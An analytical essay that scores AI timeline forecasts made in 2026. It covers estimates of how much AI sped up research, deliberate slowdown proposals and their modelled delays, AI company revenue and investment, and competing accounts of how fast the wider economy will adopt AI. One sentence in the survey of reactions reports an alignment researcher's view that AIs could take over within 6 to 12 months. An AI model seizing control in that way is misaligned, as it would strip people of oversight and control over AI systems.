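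The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of them rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work, and Davidson's result holds only if software progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware, which is the main question in dispute. The assumption about taste is also doubtful. The newest models did no better than chance on *TASTE*, a test in which they choose between research proposals. However, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, but on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

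In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model, Kokotajlo's, gave a probability below 4% to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. By keeping only the runs that match, the team therefore relied on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just failed. The team called its analysis of the failure highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about whether the parameters or the structure were at fault.

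In August, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, which would have raised uplift to only 2.5 by November. In Greenblatt's formula, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7 across all research labour, and the team's own model requires more. Reaching 3.7 in three months would have required the excess to double about every two months. Kokotajlo had chosen 2 after discounting a staff survey that averaged 4, because people overestimate their gains and researchers he respected gave lower figures. Either he discounted the survey too heavily, or METR's estimate is too high. The team's December 2025 decision to expect less speed-up before full automation also looks worse in hindsight, although the old model had overstated that speed-up.

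Bayes' rule shows how much such a surprise should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose a forecaster has 90% confidence in a model that gave the event a 4% chance, and 10% confidence in an alternative that gave it a 40% chance. After the event, the weights are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so confidence in the first model should fall from 90% to about 47%. But this calculation assumes the event certainly happened, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. An unexpected measurement is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement, and the forecasters seem to have allowed more for errors in the model.

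Tadepalli disputes the highest of the uplift figures. If AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep the newest AI, which Tadepalli converts into an uplift of about 1.3. The question is a good one because it makes people quantify the benefit. But OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding, so the 1.3 figure excludes GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli agrees that the true uplift is higher.

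Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen well behind by the spring of 2026 and caught up with its Gemini models in the autumn. If a lead in internal models sped up research as much as the forecast assumes, a company that started behind should have fallen further back. Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### What other forecasters expect

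Shortly before that autumn's surprise, simple models still gave dates in the 2030s. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill and makes deliberately conservative assumptions, including that growth is not superexponential. It forecasts only when research will be automated, not what follows.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November update went in the right direction but too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In the same survey of reactions, Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

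Two founders of Google DeepMind give similar dates for milestones they define differently. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A company could automate most of its engineering long before it had an AI that passed that test.

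*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), by Ege Erdil, is the best-known argument for much later dates. Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about two decades. He argued that models still lacked abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, that would take far more compute to develop, and that research software couldn't improve much faster than the hardware needed to test it. He also argued that growth in compute would have to slow once spending on it took up a noticeable share of the economy. The growth in time horizons since then counts against the first argument. The second depends on how well labour can replace compute, which is still unresolved. A twofold acceleration at a company that keeps buying chips doesn't settle that question.

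Surveys of researchers have given even later dates, but the dates depend heavily on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. On a question about automating every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had worked out a date.

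Over the past 18 months, people who predicted early dates have been more accurate. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd in a March 2025 article that critics had accused of repeating company hype. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

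That correction matters for forecasts that name a single year. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why this was unlikely. If a company leader now expects automated research in 12 months, Todd's rule gives a range of 12 to 36 months, much of which lies beyond 2027. The rule is also based on short-range predictions about products and benchmarks. The only people with a record of predicting superintelligence are those whose predictions have already failed.

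A good forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but misjudge which tasks it applies to. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. The forecaster expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's set, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. Such an error makes AI look far ahead of schedule or slightly behind it, depending on the tasks considered.

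### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

Nearly all the dates from the *AI 2027* team are conditional. The original timelines model assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would slow AI down, and that no catastrophe or major supply disruption would occur. The team was less clear about what its overall forecasts assumed. In August 2026, it acknowledged that some members had allowed for deliberate slowdowns and others had not, and it decided to forecast what happens if companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

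Such a forecast tells a reader how urgent a decision is, but it doesn't predict what will happen. Slowdowns stopped being hypothetical in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the team's model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the compute companies spend on making AI more capable.

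| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 60-day wait for every new model | | 126 days to superintelligence |
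| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year, for the intelligence explosion | |

Postponing the run by six weeks delays superintelligence so little because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run can start with better ones. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even two weeks would be small compared with the uncertainty in any date discussed here. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every generation of models. It still delays superintelligence by only about twice its own length, since the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

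These delays come from the model that failed to predict the acceleration of 2026, so the ranking of the measures is more credible than the number of days. The ranking is enough to judge whether the condition of no "substantial" slowdown still holds. Anthropic's delay doesn't void a forecast for 2027, a 15% cap on the whole industry plainly would, and a mandatory 90-day wait falls in between. A forecaster should decide beforehand how much modelled delay counts as "substantial".

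Forecasting an unconditional date also requires forecasting politics, which this group has done less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions and found that the technical ones had held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. Generalist forecasters may be more useful here. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Combining the panel's full set of answers with the November forecast makes the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

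That adjustment assumes a slowdown is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. This assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Governments might act in response to alarming progress in 2027, just as forecasters revised their dates in response to METR's report. But if research becomes automated by that summer, a legislature would have only a few months to pass anything.

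## Predicting the economic effect

Even if AI companies automate their research in 2027 or 2028, the wider economy will change only as fast as other businesses adopt the results. Aschenbrenner expected adoption to be sudden. Some of his critics expect it to take decades, and others think the largest gains will have little to do with research.

### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner expected onboarding, long thinking and computer use to produce a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. It would join a company like a new employee and spend weeks on a project by itself. He thought it could do basically every job people can do remotely.

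Aschenbrenner argued that a drop-in AI worker would spread much faster than earlier AI because companies would hardly have to adapt to it. A chatbot requires a lot of "schlep", or tedious work such as redesigning procedures and connecting software, for a productivity gain of perhaps 25%. A company could take on a drop-in worker using the procedures it already has for new staff. If models improve faster than businesses can integrate them, many will still be making little use of AI when the drop-in worker arrives, and the economic value of AI will jump in what he called a "sonic boom".

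A company that needs three years to rebuild its accounts department around today's models may reasonably wait if it expects a drop-in AI accountant in two. If many companies wait, adoption stays low for longer and the eventual jump is larger. This also makes the forecast hard to test in advance, because it predicts disappointing economic data until drop-in AI workers arrive.

The comparison with a new employee leaves out some of the work needed to put an AI to use. An employer has to decide what the AI may sign, spend and delete, how to check its work, and who is liable for its mistakes. A human accountant can lose a licence or be sued, and companies rely on that when they delegate. Greater capability wouldn't remove these problems, although better reliability would make them easier to solve.

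Programming is the closest thing to a test so far. A coding agent can work in the same files as a human programmer, and existing tests catch many of its errors, so a company can start using one without changing much. Epoch AI's Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. That looks like a sudden economic effect on a small scale, in one occupation. Whether other occupations will follow depends on how many share the features that made programming easy to automate.

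### Scoring the revenue forecast

Aschenbrenner forecast that a large technology company would reach $100 billion a year in revenue from AI by mid-2026. He based this on OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which was doubling every six months and which he expected to reach $10 billion by early 2025. He thought $100 billion was easy to imagine. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paying subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in $140 billion a year.

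OpenAI has grown somewhat more slowly than the trend:

| Date | Six-month doubling from $2 billion in February 2024 | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $16 billion | $13 billion |
| August 2026 | $64 billion | Over $40 billion |

OpenAI's revenue has doubled about every seven months. *Scoop* (Mills 2026), published by Axios in September, reported that the company's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion a year, but The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts actual revenue at an annual rate of only $40 billion. These figures could both be true only if sales surged in the last weeks of the quarter or the two figures count different things. The lower figure is safer to use because it is based on revenue for a completed quarter, which OpenAI reported to its investors.

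Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). By coincidence, Aschenbrenner's trend for OpenAI reaches about $80 billion in the same month. No company is known to have reached $100 billion from AI by mid-2026, so his forecast failed as he stated it. His assumptions gave a slightly later date, the autumn of 2026, because growing from $10 billion in early 2025 to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at the rate he assumed. Anthropic will pass $100 billion in January 2027 if it keeps growing at its average pace from August to October.

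The large technology companies are harder to score because they don't report AI revenue in a comparable way. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter. At that rate it would take in about $133 billion a year, but this includes ordinary computing and storage. Some of Azure's AI revenue also comes from AI developers that rent Microsoft's chips, so adding it to those developers' revenue would count their customers' money twice.

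Anthropic's figure also needs some caution. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one strong month raises it quickly. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $17 billion in the September quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, accounting choices don't explain why Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

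A forecaster who extended the revenue trend in 2024 would have been off by only months over a period in which revenue grew about 40-fold. Most people would have considered that forecast absurd. But it was a forecast of revenue, and a company can earn $81 billion a year without having built a drop-in worker.

### Scoring the investment forecast

Aschenbrenner projected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That total includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. If AI makes up at least 70% of the four companies' expected spending, they would exceed Aschenbrenner's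 worldwide figure for 2026 by themselves.

The forecast for 2027 also looks likely to come true. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion that year unless the industry deliberately slows down. But that would be an increase of less than 40%, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed that investment would roughly double every year. Spending would have to double in 2028 to reach his forecast of $2 trillion.

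The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum (2026) explains in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that investors were also worried about slower growth in search. Further doublings would require heavy borrowing or much more revenue from AI.

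Aschenbrenner used historical comparisons to argue that investing $1 trillion a year in AI is feasible. That would be about 3% of American GDP. British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of a year's British GDP between 1841 and 1850, and telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on the internet between 1996 and 2001. These examples show that an economy can spend this much on a new technology. They give less reason to expect good returns, because investors in both booms lost a great deal of money, although the railways and cables remained useful.

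The spending makes sense only if AI replaces or assists work far beyond programming. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry had revenue of $175 billion a year as of June, about a quarter of what the four companies are spending. Chips and buildings last for several years, so revenue doesn't have to match spending immediately. Aschenbrenner's answer was that white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. If the total is $30 trillion, AI companies would need revenue equal to about 3% of it to cover $1 trillion a year in spending, not counting other costs.

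Some current revenue also circulates within the industry. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their computing services, so outsiders can't tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter. Being this close to breaking even is unusual for a company growing so fast, but it doesn't show that the whole investment boom will pay off.

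### Adoption as the speed limit

The best-known rival account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

One analysis separates four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, people and companies deciding to use them, and use slowly spreading through the economy. Each stage has its own maximum speed. Better models speed up the first stage, but most of the economic benefit arrives in the last, where companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

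The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first generating stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. A better motor would not have shortened the delay much, because the owners had to learn a different way to run a factory.

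Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look accurate on old records but useless as a warning. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly when errors like this take a long time to discover.

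The idea of a drop-in worker challenges the comparison with electricity. If an AI can adapt to an existing office, nobody needs to redesign the office. Aschenbrenner could also argue that AI, unlike electric motors, will help with any redesign. The disagreement depends mainly on whether integration is mostly technical work, which capable AI will shorten, or mostly a matter of building trust, settling liability and persuading people to change, where a more capable model will help much less.

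### Broad automation and the GATE model

Other critics accept that AI could bring explosive growth but doubt that research will be the main cause. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They pointed to official estimates that private research and development added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. On these figures, even making research five times as productive would add less than one point a year to growth. AI that did ordinary jobs could add far more because there are so many such jobs.

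The official figure covers only private research during a period when research grew slowly, so it can't show what a millionfold increase in research effort would do. Soon after the article appeared, Erdil and Barnett helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in the broader view.

GATE, a model that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues published at Epoch AI in 2025, shows how broad automation could work. It connects AI development, automation and the economy in a loop:

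1. Investors pay for chips and for research into better hardware and software, which increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Companies need further compute to run the AI on those tasks.
3. AI does the automated tasks, and people move to the ones that remain.
4. Output rises, and investors put part of the gain into more compute and other capital.

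A stripped-down example shows why the share of tasks matters so much. Suppose all tasks are equally important, AI does as much of the automated ones as anyone wants, and all workers move to the others. If AI automates a share f, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if tasks can't replace each other (σ near 0) | Output if σ is 0.5 |
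|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 30% | 1.4× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× |

In one example, automating the first tenth of the economy barely changes output, while going from half to nine-tenths multiplies it by 5 to 25. Modest economic effects over a long period therefore don't rule out very fast growth later. The example ignores the scarcity of machines, land and energy and assumes that workers change jobs instantly, so the large increases are upper limits.

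In its basic form, GATE treats a task as automated once there is enough effective compute. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, since they argue that companies may take decades to automate a task that AI can already do. GATE also assumes that investors look ahead and respond to future profits, whereas real investors may stop investing after a bad quarter. The model is most useful for exploring how its assumptions interact, and a forecaster who takes a growth rate from it should lower the rate to allow for slow adoption.

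### Whether automated research comes first

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that regulation and social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but argued that automating AI research would be enough to start the rest of the changes he forecast. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to automate the work of its own staff, who understand the tools better than anyone and can see within days whether they help. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore shortest in the AI industry, the one this forecast depends on.

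Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while only about a quarter of American businesses use AI at all. Slow adoption by other businesses is therefore weak evidence that AI companies won't automate their research.

Erdil and Barnett would answer that a researcher's job requires many ordinary abilities, such as keeping track of a long project and working with other people. An AI with all of these abilities could do many other jobs, so broad automation would begin before AI had fully taken over research. The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly fit either order. Programming came first, and it both sped up research at Anthropic and brought in much of the industry's new revenue.

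In Aschenbrenner's account, superintelligent systems would then speed up research in other fields. He expected robots to delay the effects in the physical world by a few years at most, because he thought the remaining problems were mainly in software. To show that faster growth is possible, he borrowed a table from the economist Robin Hanson:

| Way of life | Became dominant | Time for the world economy to double |
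|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Science and commerce | AD 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | AD 1903 | 15 years |

The three transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of about 270, 15 and 4. Another transition within that range would cut it to between three weeks and almost four years. The table gives good reason to think that growth can change pace, but three transitions, each smaller than the last, give almost no guidance about the size or date of another.

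### What businesses and workers reported in 2026

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much AI changed coding activity, software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages describe the same developers, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, or about 19% more releases for each doubling of activity. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. The study is the best of this group because it measures outputs closer to what customers might value, and it supports the view that other stages limit the gains.

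A delayed effect is still possible. A team that writes a large program in half the time may not release it until a year later, and some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a new release.

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey of businesses, which found that a quarter of them use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. The share of businesses that use AI can be well below the share of employees who do, because a small shop counts as much as a bank.

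In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that hadn't grown. If the drop-in worker had arrived, this share should be rising quickly. But it is a crude measure, because a company that saved 1% last year and 10% this year counts as affected both times, and competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

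Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because others may stop hiring instead, which doesn't appear as a layoff. Goldman believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

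Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment to 319,000 jobs above trend. Spending on building AI may so far have created more American jobs than companies say AI has eliminated, although the two figures measure different things. The construction jobs depend on continued investment, and jobs lost to AI are unlikely to return.

These weak effects are compatible with the extraordinary revenue figures. You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market is about one-thousandth the size of the world economy. Even if customers gained five dollars for every dollar they spent, their total gain would be half a percent of world output, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

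### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

Few studies have asked forecasters how faster AI research would affect society. One that did is *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration. The pilot defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At one order of magnitude a year, that means six orders of magnitude in two years.

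| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research. They would have learned little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, because many of them already expected this by 2027. They disagreed about the consequences, including the likelihood of extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of Covid or a year in which world energy use doubled or halved. Both groups considered such events more likely when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap between their forecasts remained.

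The two groups' written reasons explain much of the difference between their forecasts. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected that to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied general intelligence, and thought physical limits and human intervention would restrain the effects. The two groups had agreed on how fast AI would advance, and their disagreement here is again about adoption.

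Eighteen people are too few for precise percentages, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Energy use is also a very demanding test. In Aschenbrenner's projection for 2030, AI would consume as much electricity as the United States generated in 2024, which is only a few percent of the energy the world uses. AI could therefore transform office work completely without coming close to doubling world energy use.

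The question about acceleration is still open but more urgent. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled, but at one company and on a different measure. Any qualifying two-year period has to begin by the end of 2026, so the pace would have to average about three times the old one over 2027 and 2028.

### Indicators that would separate the accounts

Today's low profits and small job losses can't settle the matter, since all of these accounts allow for them. The predictions differ more clearly as models improve:

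| Indicator | Adoption sets the pace | Broad automation | Research comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI companies | Growth slows while models keep improving | Keeps multiplying each year | May slow if companies use their chips for research |
| Source of revenue | Programming and a few other easy uses | Many occupations | Mostly programming |
| Time from buying an AI agent to a measurable saving | Stays at a year or more | Falls to weeks | Falls first inside AI companies |
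| Software releases compared with code written | The gap persists | The gap closes across the economy | The gap closes first inside AI companies |
| Pace of AI progress | Little affected by AI's help | Rises as revenue pays for more compute | Keeps rising even without more chips |

Revenue is the easiest of these to follow. You and Bye point out that if the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, so growth must either slow before then or transform the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, and tripling again would bring it above $300 billion by August 2027. Anthropic's growth from the end of July to the end of October was 2.4-fold on an annualized basis, far below its pace in early 2026, and the company has warned that growth will slow further, perhaps sharply.

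A slowdown could mean either that customers have little further use for AI or that the companies lack the chips to serve them. Prices help distinguish these explanations, because unused capacity lowers them and a shortage raises them. The time a company needs to get value from a new agent is a more direct test of the drop-in worker. Surveys like McKinsey's could measure it by asking companies when they bought the agent, when it first saved money and how much work they had to reorganise in between.
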